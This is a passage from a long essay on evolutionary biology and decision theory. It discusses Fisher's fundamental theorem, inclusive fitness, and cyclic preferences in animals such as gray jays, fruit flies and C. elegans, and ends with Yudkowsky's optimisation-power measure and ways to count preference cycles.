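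Many readers took Fisher to mean that mean fitness can never fall. But he knew that it could, and in 1941 he constructed an example himself. In 1972 George Price proposed the reading that most specialists now accept, on which the theorem covers only part of the change. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, a paper from 2021, gives a simple version for asexual types that reproduce continuously. If type $i$ has fitness $f_i$, then

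$$\frac{d\bar{f}}{dt} = \sum_i \frac{dp_i}{dt}\,f_i + \sum_i p_i\,\frac{df_i}{dt}.$$

The first sum is the effect of changes in the types' shares, with every fitness held at its present value, and it always equals the variance in fitness. The second sum is the effect of changes in the fitnesses, and it can be negative. Fisher's theorem is about the first sum, but it uses the average effects of genes instead of the fitnesses of types.

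Fisher did not expect mean fitness to keep rising. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020), the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen points out that ten pages after the theorem, Fisher subtracted one term for the deterioration of the environment and another for crowding. Grafen extends this into a model in which the best value of some trait moves at a steady speed and the population ends up trailing it at a constant distance. The increase in mean fitness from selection then exactly offsets the decrease from the changing environment.

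### Defectors who replace cooperators

Mean fitness can also fall even when nothing outside the population changes. Suppose that organisms meet in random pairs, and that each would have one offspring if left alone. A cooperator gives up one offspring so that its partner can have three more, while a defector gives up nothing.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's offspring | 3 | 0 |
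| Defector's offspring | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A defector has one more offspring than a cooperator would with the same partner, so the share of defectors grows every generation. If the share of cooperators is $x$, cooperators average $3x$ offspring, defectors average $1 + 3x$, and the population averages $1 + 2x$.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators | Defectors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
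| 99% | 2.97 | 3.97 | 2.98 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Mean fitness falls from 3, when everyone cooperates, to 1, when nobody does. Fisher's theorem is true throughout. If the same numbers are rates in the continuous equation, then when half the population cooperates, the first sum is +0.25, because fitter defectors are replacing cooperators. The second sum is −0.75, because everyone meets fewer cooperators as they decline. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.5. In balanced rock-paper-scissors, the two sums always cancel.

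Biologists disagree about whether to call the +0.25 the effect of natural selection. Grafen thinks they should. Fisher wanted a mathematical version of Darwin's argument that selection improves organisms. This requires a way to isolate selection's contribution, and Grafen complains that Fisher's opponents have not suggested an alternative to his. Birch replies that selection also changes the average effects of genes, by changing how common the genes are. As a compromise, the philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes what selection does in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the make-up of the population. Birch thinks this is empty in cases like the one above, because selection cannot act without changing that make-up.

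Birch's objection is hard to reject here because only selection is removing the cooperators, so selection is responsible for the loss of 0.75 as well as the gain of 0.25. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) also accepts that Fisher's theorem does not fully account for selection's effect on mean fitness.

### A score that depends on the population

A defector has a fitness of 3.97 when almost everyone cooperates and 1.03 when almost nobody does, so defecting has no fixed place in a ranking of outcomes by fitness. Defectors are fitter than cooperators within any one population, even though a population of cooperators has a higher mean fitness than a population of defectors. Selection depends only on the comparison within a population, since the two populations never compete.

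The share of defectors rises at every step, so selection does maximise that share, but saying so only restates where the population ends up. Hanson had this kind of description in mind when he complained that any behaviour can count as optimising something.

Even this kind of description fails if the population returns to exactly the mixture it started from, as in balanced rock-paper-scissors. No quantity that depends only on the mixture can rise throughout the cycle, for the same reason that $u(A)$ cannot be greater than $u(A)$. If the three types beat each other in a cycle but the swings die down, the product of their shares rises until the shares are equal. But this product measures how evenly mixed the population is, not how well adapted its members are.

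The case of the cooperators is not unusual. Birch reports that more than 50 years of research on fitness that depends on gene frequencies has found that mean fitness does not reliably increase and is rarely at a maximum when evolution stops. In some models, a population settles where fitness is at a minimum and may then split into groups that evolve in different directions.

### When mating breaks up good combinations

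The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as climbing hills in a landscape whose height is mean fitness. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak, even though the fitness of each genetic type is fixed. He concluded that the idea of such a landscape was mistaken.

A simpler example shows how mating can lower mean fitness. Suppose each organism carries one copy of each of two genes. The first gene has versions A and a, and the second has versions B and b. The matched combinations, AB and ab, have a fitness of 1.2, and the mismatched ones, Ab and aB, have a fitness of 0.8.

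1. At first, half the population is AB and half is ab, so mean fitness is 1.2.
2. They mate at random, so half of all couples have one AB parent and one ab parent.
3. If offspring inherit the two genes independently, half of the offspring of these couples are mismatched.
4. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness falls to 1.1.

Selection then removes many of the mismatched organisms, but mating produces more, and the mean in the following generation is about 1.06.

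A defender of hill-climbing could blame recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, rather than selection for the outcome in this example, and that seems fair. But in a sexual species, the effects of selection on the parents reach the offspring only through mating, so we can't predict whether the species will reach a peak without accounting for recombination.

### Individuals as maximisers

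Biologists who study animal behaviour usually assume instead that each organism acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, given what it can do and what others are doing. The population of defectors fits this assumption because each defector has one offspring and would have none if it alone cooperated, although all of them would have three if they all cooperated. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that, conversely, mean fitness can be at its maximum while some individuals would do better in another equilibrium. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, distinguishes four maximisation principles, which concern either mean or individual fitness and either equilibrium or change, and argues that none of them implies any of the others.

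An organism can also pass on its genes by helping relatives, who are likely to share them. Biologists therefore usually take the quantity that organisms seem to maximise to be inclusive fitness, which William Hamilton defined in 1964. In simple cases it has three parts:

- the number of offspring the individual would have if others neither helped nor harmed it;
- the effect of its own behaviour on that number;
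- the effect of its behaviour on the number of offspring others have, multiplied by its relatedness to them.

Relatedness, written $r$, is 1 for an identical twin, ½ for a full sibling and 0 for a random member of the population. Under Hamilton's rule, an act that leaves the actor with $c$ fewer offspring and a relative with $b$ more raises the actor's inclusive fitness when $rb > c$.

In the example, a cooperator's inclusive fitness is $1 - 1 + 3r = 3r$, and a defector's is 1. Cooperation therefore spreads if partners are full siblings, because $3r$ is then 1.5, but not if they meet at random, because $3r$ is then 0.

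Inclusive fitness does not count the help an individual receives, so each behaviour's inclusive fitness does not depend on the share of cooperators, and the two behaviours have a fixed ranking. As defectors take over a population of random pairs, average inclusive fitness rises from 0 to 1, while the average number of offspring falls from 3 to 1.

Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, give another reason for leaving the help an individual receives out of its inclusive fitness. Because an organism can change its own behaviour but not its partners' genes, evolution can make it look designed to maximise its inclusive fitness, but not its total number of offspring.

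### When effects do not add up

The fixed ranking depends on the effects of helping being additive, meaning that a cooperator gives its partner three extra offspring whatever the partner does. Suppose instead that two cooperators who meet each have two further offspring, like two hunters who catch more than twice as much together as either would alone. In random pairs, cooperators then average $5x$ offspring and defectors still average $1 + 3x$, so cooperators do better than defectors when they are more than half of the population and worse when they are less than half.

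It is also unclear how much of the extra benefit each hunter caused, so Hamilton's definition no longer gives a definite answer. Levin and Grafen concede this but reply that the problem is usually small in practice. Evolution often proceeds through variants that change behaviour only slightly, such as one that makes an animal cooperate on one more occasion in a hundred. The animal's relatives may carry the same variant, but they are unlikely to make the extra effort on the same occasion, so the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects.

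This is a good argument for using inclusive fitness to predict which way selection will change a given population. But it does not restore a ranking that holds for every population, because the losses and gains in fitness from hunting together can still depend on how many others do it.

### Grafen's links and their critics

Gardner, in *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), treats Fisher's theorem as the formal basis for the view that organisms appear to have fitness as their purpose, even if they do not achieve it perfectly. But Fisher's theorem is about a population's mean fitness, so applying it to individuals requires a further argument. Grafen has tried to provide that argument in a project he calls Formal Darwinism.

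He starts with a range of possible traits and a quantity that depends on an individual's trait. An individual is optimal if no possible trait would give it more of that quantity. He then uses two ideas to connect optimality with changes in genes. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some conceivable inherited score would change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some possible trait if it were present. Grafen proved four links:

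1. If every individual is optimal, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all are equally short of optimal, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes in line with how well its carriers do.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is optimal.

He first proved these links for organisms that do not affect one another, with the number of offspring as the quantity. In 2006 he extended them to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity. Both versions assume that there are no mutations and that fitness does not depend on how common a type is.

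Okasha and Paternotte accept the links but doubt that they support what biologists assume about behaviour. The links do not imply that selection will produce optimal organisms, because they would hold even if the range of possible traits were tiny and genetic obstacles kept most organisms far from the best of them. Sickle-cell anaemia shows how such an obstacle can arise. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy do best, but two such parents can have children with two copies or none, so selection cannot make everyone optimal.

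Birch uses the same kind of case to show that Grafen's conditions are not equivalent to a stable equilibrium. A population can be stable with all three combinations present, although its members differ in fitness and there is still scope for selection. Conversely, if everyone has one A and one B, the best combination, then everyone is optimal and there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But in the next generation a quarter will have two As and a quarter two Bs, so the population was not at a stable equilibrium.

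Grafen himself has drawn attention to these cases and admitted that they may call into question the value of the links. But he regards them as exceptional and expects something close to maximisation in general. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows they are exceptional, since genes often interact. The success of research that assumes maximisation may be evidence that such obstacles are rare, but then the support for the assumption comes from that research rather than from the links.

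Peter Hammerstein suggests that the obstacles are temporary. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar, which makes several stops for genetic reasons before it reaches a final stop where individuals do as well as they can. A mutation might, for example, protect people from malaria without the risk of anaemia. Birch thinks this may be right for some traits, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the necessary mutations occur. Okasha and Paternotte also note that the replicator equation does not always take a population to an equilibrium where individuals do as well as they can, and the widening swings of rock-paper-scissors are an example.

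Andy Gardner and John Welch have proposed a way to include fitness that depends on how common a type is. They treat the make-up of the population as part of the environment that everyone shares, so each population has a best type. This is like treating "Billy when the alternative is Joey" as a separate option. It makes each comparison consistent, but the best type can change when the population does.

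### What the recent defences claim

Levin and Grafen accept most of Birch's conclusion. They agree that nobody has shown in a fully general model that organisms maximise inclusive fitness, but they defend inclusive fitness as an organising framework and an approximation. Its great practical advantage is that a biologist can often apply it by watching who helps whom, counting offspring and estimating relatedness, without knowing which genes affect the behaviour. They add that researchers assume maximisation when they test ideas about behaviour, and usually cannot test that assumption.

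A more recent dispute is about whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity. In 2019 Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argued that it gives absurd results and proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the offspring an individual owes to help from others. In one of their examples, two animals can produce two offspring only if one breeds and the other helps, and one of the two chooses its role. They argued that the breeder's inclusive fitness is 0, because all its offspring depend on help, while the helper's is $2r$. The animal that chooses should therefore help, which is absurd.

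Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this misreads Hamilton. His definition removes only the effects of how an individual's neighbours differ from the population average, so it keeps the help that everyone can expect. By helping instead of breeding, the first animal would lose two offspring and give its partner two, a net change of $-2 + 2r$. This is negative unless the two animals are genetically identical, so the first animal should breed.

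Wild and West also argue that folk inclusive fitness counts some benefits twice. Suppose that a gene makes siblings help one another, at a cost of 1 offspring and a benefit of 1.5. Hamilton's rule gives 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so the gene should decline. Folk inclusive fitness includes half of the benefit for giving help and half for receiving it, so it gives 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and wrongly predicts that the gene will spread. Fromhage and Jennions propose correcting this by asking what would change if only the actor behaved differently, but Wild and West show that in their example this gives the inclusive fitness effect again.

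Their defence is convincing against this rival, but it does not answer Birch's and Okasha's objections. Wild and West describe maximisation as a useful approximation, and much of their mathematics assumes that variants differ only slightly. Their version of the definition keeps the average effects of the population, so in the example of the cooperators a typical individual's inclusive fitness equals the mean number of offspring. Average inclusive fitness therefore falls from 3 to 1 instead of rising, although defecting is still better than cooperating by 1 at every stage.

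### Yudkowsky's two descriptions of evolution

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) is about why people want so many things besides descendants. He wrote that within each species evolution is "purely obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness", and that "one pure utility function" had splintered into a thousand human desires. But in June 2008 he wrote that evolution has no consistent utility function.

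Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, but they are easier to reconcile if the first describes the criterion that selection applies at each step and the second describes a ranking of long-run results. At every step, variants that leave more copies than their competitors become more common. Selection by this unchanging criterion took the cooperators from three offspring each to one. Among the side-blotched lizards, it favours yellow males when orange ones are common, then blue males, then orange ones again. In the same way, a girl who always chooses the boy who is better on more qualities applies one rule consistently and still has cyclic preferences.

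Fisher's theorem, on Price's reading, also fits this distinction. It measures the gain from one step using genes' current average effects, and does not rank the populations that many steps will produce.

A criterion for each step need not give every outcome a number, so the distinction does not fully justify the phrase "one pure utility function". Limiting the claim to evolution within a species, as Yudkowsky did, does not justify it either. That limit excludes foxes and rabbits, which evolve against each other, but the three kinds of male lizard belong to the same species.

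However, his main argument in the essay does not depend on a utility function. He argues that our ancestors' brains evolved to find sugar, fat and sex rewarding because these things were associated with reproduction, and that we still want them when they are not. This requires only that animals with such tastes left more descendants than their competitors at the time.

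## Cyclic choice in animals shaped by selection

In the 2008 discussion, one reader thought evolution should make circular preferences uncommon. Suppose a bird prefers bush A to bush B, B to C, and C to A, and flies off whenever it sees a bush it prefers. It will spend the day flying, using up energy and exposing itself to hawks, while a bird with a consistent ranking settles down to eat. The circling bird loses energy much as the victim of a money pump loses money, though nobody is exploiting it. The consistent bird will probably raise more chicks, so if the difference is inherited, the circling type should die out.

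*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) gives two further reasons to expect evolution to equip animals with a scale of values. First, a scale requires an animal to inherit less information. An animal that inherited a separate answer for each pair of foods would need 45 answers for 10 foods and 4,950 for 100. With a scale, it needs only 10 or 100 values and a way of comparing them. Second, a scale helps an animal deal with new situations. An animal has too few offspring to learn from them which feeding places are good. If it instead finds food rewarding to the extent that food helped its ancestors reproduce, it can judge a new place after a few visits.

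But selection removes a cycle only if acting on it leaves animals with fewer offspring. If the three bushes rarely grow near one another, the circling bird loses almost nothing. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) points out that what matters is how a rule affects reproductive success, so a bad decision may be a side effect of a rule that usually works. Counting wins, the rule behind the boyfriend cycle, could be such a rule. *The roots of rationality* (Bhui, Dorst and colleagues) notes that choosing the option with the most points in its favour works well when each point is about equally informative.

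Bhui and colleagues also distinguish the economist's idea of rationality, which is consistent choice, from the biologist's, which is behaviour that maximises fitness. An animal can choose consistently without maximising fitness. A bird that always chose the bush with the fewest berries would be consistent but would soon starve. It is less obvious whether an animal can maximise fitness without choosing consistently, and the argument that evolution eliminates cyclic preferences depends on the answer.

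### Insurance against bad luck

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that it can. Their model animal can store up to 40 units of energy, and its best choice depends on its reserves and on which options it expects to have later. For three options, the choices that maximise its fitness are:

| Options on offer | Reserves up to 14 | Reserves 15 to 38 | Reserves 39 or 40 |
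|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | B | A |
| B or C | C | C | C |
| A or C | C | A | A |

When its energy reserves are low, the animal ranks C first, then B, then A. When they are almost full, it ranks A first, then C, then B. In between, it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, which is a cycle. This cycle remains even if the animal has exactly 20 units of energy at every choice, whereas the prisoner's cycle disappeared once the jailer took account of the prisoner's hunger and thirst.

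It arises because an option the animal turns down now may save it later. For a smaller example with simpler arithmetic, suppose an animal must find at least one meal in two days to survive. It spends each day at one of two feeding sites, and both sites are available on both days.

| Site | Killed by a predator | Survives and eats | Survives but goes hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 25% | 75% |
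| B | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 70% | 10% |

On the second day, its best choice is simple. If it has already eaten, it should go to the safer site. If it hasn't, it should go to the site where it is more likely to survive and eat. The best choice on the first day depends on the pair:

1. **A or B.** If it starts at A, it has a 25 per cent chance of eating and can then stay there safely. Otherwise it goes to B, where it has a 40 per cent chance. Its overall chance of survival is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 55 per cent. If it starts at B, the chance is 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 58 per cent, so it should start at B.
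2. **B or C.** If it starts at B, its chance is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.7, or 65.5 per cent. If it starts at C, its chance is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 66.5 per cent, so it should start at C.
3. **A or C.** If it starts at A, its chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7, or 77.5 per cent. If it starts at C, its chance is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 77 per cent, so it should start at A.

This is the cycle in the middle column of the first table. The animal can risk a hungry day at A if it has C to fall back on, but not if it has only B. An animal that applied one fixed ranking of the three sites to every pair would be less likely to survive in at least one of those pairs, so selection here would act against consistent animals.

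If all three sites will be open on the second day, whichever two are open on the first, the animal's chance of survival is 77.5 per cent if it starts at A, 77 per cent at C and 71.5 per cent at B, so its choices are consistent. Its choices are consistent whenever the future does not depend on today's pair, because each option then gives the same chance of survival whichever other option it is paired with.

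The animal therefore has a utility function if the description of each option includes what the animal can fall back on, so that "A with B available tomorrow" differs from "A with C available tomorrow". Maurice redescribed staying at home in the same way, but the redescription is easier to justify here because the difference changes the animal's chance of survival. It also helps with prediction, because someone who knows the dangers and the food at each site can work out the animal's choices in advance.

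Researchers could test this explanation by offering some animals the same pair for days at a time and others a random pair at each choice. If the cycle comes from insurance, it should appear in the first group and disappear in the second, once the animals have learned what to expect.

### Foods that signal what is coming

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) describes another way in which the best choices can be intransitive. According to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, this can happen because options might appear or disappear in the future. The options an animal sees now can carry information about what it will find later. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* adds that foods take different amounts of time to handle, so an animal that prefers an orange to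 a banana and a banana to an apple should not necessarily prefer the orange to the apple.

Suppose an orange provides 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to eat, a banana provides 8 and takes 6 minutes, and an apple provides 6 and takes 2 minutes. While the animal eats, it gives up the energy it could have found elsewhere, which is 0.4 units a minute in a poor season and 0.6 in a good one.

| Fruit | Net gain in a poor season | Net gain in a good season |
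|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Banana | 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 | 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 |
| Apple | 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 | 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 |

Within each season the animal has a consistent ranking, and the two rankings are opposites. If oranges and apples appear together only in good seasons, while either of the other pairs indicates a poor one, the animal should choose the orange over the banana and the banana over the apple in poor seasons, but the apple over the orange in good ones. An observer who knew nothing about the seasons would record a cycle, but comparing only choices made in the same season would remove it.

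These models show that selection need not remove every cycle in behaviour, but they do not establish that any real animal's cycles arise this way, since a cycle could equally be a side effect of a crude rule.

### Honeybees and gray jays

In 1994, the biologist Sharoni Shafir reported that some honeybees chose intransitively among artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. Shafir took this to support the idea that bees compare flowers with one another instead of giving each a value of its own.

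A later experiment used gray jays, which store food for the winter. In the autumn of 1997, twelve wild jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario, chose between two wire-mesh tubes with raisins inside. To reach a larger reward, a jay had to hop further into the tube, which presumably felt more dangerous.

- Option a was one raisin, 28 cm into the tube.
- Option b was two raisins, 42 cm in.
- Option c was three raisins, 56 cm in.

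Each jay made 50 choices in a row between the options in each pair, and the order of the pairs varied from bird to bird. All twelve chose a over b more than half the time (71 per cent of trials on average) and b over c more than half the time (82 per cent on average). But they chose a over c in only 48 per cent of trials, where transitivity would lead us to expect a clear preference for a.

This is good evidence against a single fixed value for each option, but weaker evidence of a full cycle. Five of the jays chose c over a more often than not, six did the opposite and one split its choices evenly. The preference for c was statistically significant in three of the five when each was tested alone, but in none after correcting for testing twelve birds. Four of the five also violated the triangle inequality, which is harder to explain by rankings that change. The bird with the largest violation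 chose a over b in 78 per cent of trials and b over c in every trial, but c over a in only 26 trials out of 50.

Tversky's threshold rule would explain the pattern fairly well. One extra raisin may not have been worth a longer hop, while two sometimes were. But the jays' circumstances also differed between the tests. At the average rates of choice, a jay collected about 65 raisins in the test of a against b and about 109 in that of b against c. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue from work on starlings that differences in an animal's state can make its choices look irrational when they are not.

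The 50 choices in a row also gave the jays some reason to expect the same pair to continue, as in the insurance model. But the experiment did not measure how many jays survived or bred, so it cannot show whether the intransitive birds did worse than consistent ones would have.

### Starlings and fruit flies

Other experiments have found consistent choices. Bateson (2002) trained starlings to choose among three sources of food, one that always gave the same number of pellets and two that varied by different amounts. She offered the birds each pair and all three together, and found no overall evidence of intransitivity. In another experiment, starlings chose among five options that differed in how long the food took to arrive, or among six that differed in the chance of getting any. Their choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the preference for the best of three options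 over the worst to be at least as strong as the preference for the best over the middle one or the middle one over the worst. Within each set, the options differed in only one quality, so Tversky's theorem gives little reason to expect cycles.

Mates differ in many qualities at once, as the boys did in Foster's example. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, bred females from ten inbred lines, so all the females in a line were genetically identical. They put a male with two females from different lines and recorded which one he mated with within two hours. They tested all 45 pairs of lines, with at least ten males for each pair.

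Ten lines make 120 sets of three. In the first experiment, 95 per cent of these were transitive, which leaves about six cycles. Choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce about 30. A repeat also gave 95 per cent, and males from an unrelated strain gave 99 per cent. Blind males, and males tested in the dark, produced no cycles. Males that could not see and also could not detect certain chemicals on the females mated too rarely for the researchers to measure their preferences.

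But each male made only one choice, so the results can only show whether there are cycles in the pooled choices of a population. Birnbaum showed with the lottery data that pooled choices can look orderly even when most individuals have cycles. Arbuthnott and colleagues reply that unrelated groups of males chose in similar ways, which makes it less likely that pooling has hidden much disagreement, though this is still indirect evidence about any one male. Some females were also more willing to mate than others, so the choices were not purely the males' own. In a separate test with decapitated females, which could not respond, males generally spent more time near females from the line that had been more popular in the mating trials, but not in every pair.

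The researchers counted the offspring of females from nine of the lines to find out whether the choices helped males reproduce. Across all nine, the popular lines were not reliably the most productive. One line was very productive but unpopular, and the researchers found a significant link between popularity and offspring only when they left it out. When they adjusted the choices for the females' willingness to mate, 88 per cent of the sets of three were still transitive, but the adjusted preferences did not correlate with the number of offspring.

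The flies are therefore much better evidence of consistency than of reproductive success. The males passed over the productive line in pair after pair, which was consistent but probably lost them offspring. The adjustment doesn't prove that male choice is useless, because it might also have removed some of the males' own preferences if they tended to prefer willing females.

### Worms and hungry monkeys

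The clearest example of cyclic choice comes from the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 2019, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reported that worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the voting paradox, in which a group's choices form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent. They traced the cycle to the way smells affect one another's signals inside single sensory neurons, which would mean that a worm doesn't respond to each smell independently.

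Like Tversky, the researchers looked for conditions that would produce a cycle. They first tested many combinations of smells, then adjusted the doses of the most promising three until the cycle was robust. This shows that the worms' preferences can be cyclic, but not that the worms often face such a cycle in the soil or lose offspring because of it.

A more recent experiment gave the same species a choice between real foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) reports that the worms choose as if they were maximising a utility function. The test was stricter than one based on choices between pairs, because it covered amounts as well as kinds of food and looked for contradictions that appear only when several choices are combined. The worms' choices are therefore consistent in the economist's sense, but the test does not show whether the bacteria they prefer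 leave them with more offspring, which is how a biologist would measure success.

The two results are compatible, because a worm could have cyclic preferences among three carefully chosen doses of scent and still rank the foods it usually eats consistently. We would expect roughly this pattern if selection removed only the cycles that reduced fitness.

Similar evidence comes from monkeys. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* compared monkeys' food choices when they were sated, not sated and hungry. Hunger made their choices more consistent. One monkey, Ada, produced several cycles when sated, but she faced each pair only twice in each condition, and sometimes split her choices between apple and sweet potato or between sweet potato and white bread. Her cycles may therefore have been noise from near-indifference, and a sated monkey would lose very little from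 them.

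## Measuring, choosing and learning when the ranking contains a cycle

A system can steer towards outcomes it ranks highly even if some of those outcomes form a cycle. Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how well a system steers, and it still gives an answer in such cases. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. This gives the chance that a random selection would do as well. Optimisation power, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

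$$\text{power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{outcomes ranked at least as high}}{\text{possible outcomes}}.$$

Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. With eight strictly ranked outcomes, reaching the best scores 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is at least as good. Reaching the second best scores 2 bits, the third best about 1.4 and the worst 0.

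Now suppose that the top three outcomes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that all three beat the other five. "At least as high" can then mean two things:

- **Direct comparisons only.** Apart from A itself, only C is at least as good as A. That makes two outcomes in eight, so A scores 2 bits.
- **Chains of comparisons.** B also counts as at least as good as A, because B beats C and C beats A. That makes three outcomes in eight, so A scores about 1.4 bits.

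On either reading, B and C score the same as A. A system that moves from A to C, then to B and back to A, gets an outcome it prefers at every step, but its score never changes. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that nobody can interpret a system as optimising while it churns through a cycle. However, a system that started at the worst outcome and reached A did optimise, even though A is in a cycle. This would be untrue only if all eight outcomes belonged to one cycle, because chains would then connect every outcome to every other and they would all score 0.

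The reading that counts chains is better. A, B and C all have the same score, and random selection picks one of them three times in eight, whereas a score of 2 bits should mean that it does as well only one time in four.

### What the bits leave out

Several readers objected that the measure ignores how hard the search was. One pointed out that the "best" method is usually an exhaustive search if nobody counts the time or the number of outcomes examined. Someone who inspects all eight outcomes and someone who sees the answer at once both score 3 bits. Another reader made a similar objection under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up post from October 2008, saying that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems to take less skill than finding the highest of many hills, even if both peaks occupy the same share of the ground.

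Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching, so he wanted the measure to describe only how small the target was. Measuring how impressive a solution is would require something more complicated. He had already suggested one refinement in *Optimization*, dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By that standard he called evolution stupid because it uses far more time and material than human engineers do, even though people cannot yet build a butterfly.

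The refinement also penalises going round the cycle. If each move takes an hour, a system that reaches A in one move has an efficiency of 1.4 bits an hour. If it then goes round the cycle three times, it still has 1.4 bits but has spent ten hours, so its efficiency falls to 0.14 bits an hour.

In both versions, the score depends on how outcomes are counted. If the worst of eight strictly ranked outcomes is split into nine varieties, there are 16 outcomes, and reaching the best scores 4 bits instead of 3. One reader complained that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the space. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal to approximate. The measure is most reliable for comparing two systems that face the same list of outcomes.

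### Counting circular triples

The simplest way to measure cyclicity in a whole set of preferences is to count the circular triples, the sets of three options that form a cycle. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, trace this approach to Kendall and Smith, who introduced a "coefficient of consistency" in 1940.

Nobody has to inspect every set of three. If there are no ties, a set that does not form a cycle contains exactly one option that beats the other two. An option that wins $w$ of its comparisons beats both others in $w(w-1)/2$ sets. With $n$ options, the number of circular triples is therefore

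$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

In the example with eight outcomes, A, B and C each win six comparisons, and the others win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Of the 56 sets of three outcomes, 55 contain one that beats both others, and the remaining set is a cycle.

Kendall's coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the largest possible count, so it is 1 when there are no circular triples and 0 when there are as many as possible. Eight options can have at most 20 circular triples, so the coefficient here is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce 14 circular triples on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.3. For the fruit flies, with about six cycles among ten lines of females and a maximum of 40, the coefficient is about 0.85.

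The count also detects longer cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triple. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument works for cycles of any length, so preferences with no circular triples have no cycles.

But the number of circular triples doesn't measure how strong each preference is. Two people can have the same number even if one prefers Micky to Billy only slightly and the other strongly, although the first is much closer to having a consistent ranking.

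### Splitting preferences into a scale and a cycle

If we know how strong each preference is, we can measure how much of the pattern a utility function could reproduce. Suppose a person prefers a to b by 3, b to c by 2, and c to a by 1. These margins are values of a pairwise preference function, as in Tversky's model. If they were differences on a single scale, they would add up to zero round the cycle, because it starts and ends at the same value, but here they add up to 6.

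To find the cyclic component, we divide this total equally among the three pairs, which gives 2 for each. Subtracting this component leaves the part that fits a scale.

| Pair | Margin | Cyclic component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b over c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| c over a | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The remainder fits a scale on which b and c are tied and a is one point above them. We can also find this scale directly by averaging each option's margins against all three options, including itself. The averages are 2/3 for a and −1/3 for both b and c.

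The squares of the margins add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The squares of the cyclic component add up to 12, and those of the remainder to 2. These two sums always add up to the total, because the two parts are at right angles when we treat each set of margins as a vector. Here the cyclic component makes up 12/14 of the total, or about 86 per cent. No other scale comes closer to the original margins, if we measure closeness by squared differences.

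Electrical engineers split the current in a circuit by the same method, according to Zwicker (1991), in *The voters’ paradox, spin, and the Borda count*. He calls the total round the cycle its "spin", and shows that a strong enough scale can mask it. Suppose x, y and z are one point apart on a scale, and a cyclic component adds $\beta$ to x over y, to y over z and to z over x. The margins are then:

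- x over y by $1 + \beta$
- y over z by $1 + \beta$
- x over z by $2 - \beta$

If $\beta$ is less than 2, the person prefers x to z and has a consistent ranking. If it is more than 2, she has a cycle. Singh and Davidov use an example like this to show that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

The gray jays are a borderline case. Taking the margin as the excess over 50 per cent, on average they preferred a to b by 21 points, b to c by 32 and c to a by only 2. If their preferences had fitted a single scale, they would have preferred a to c by 53 points. The cyclic component makes up about 69 per cent of the total.

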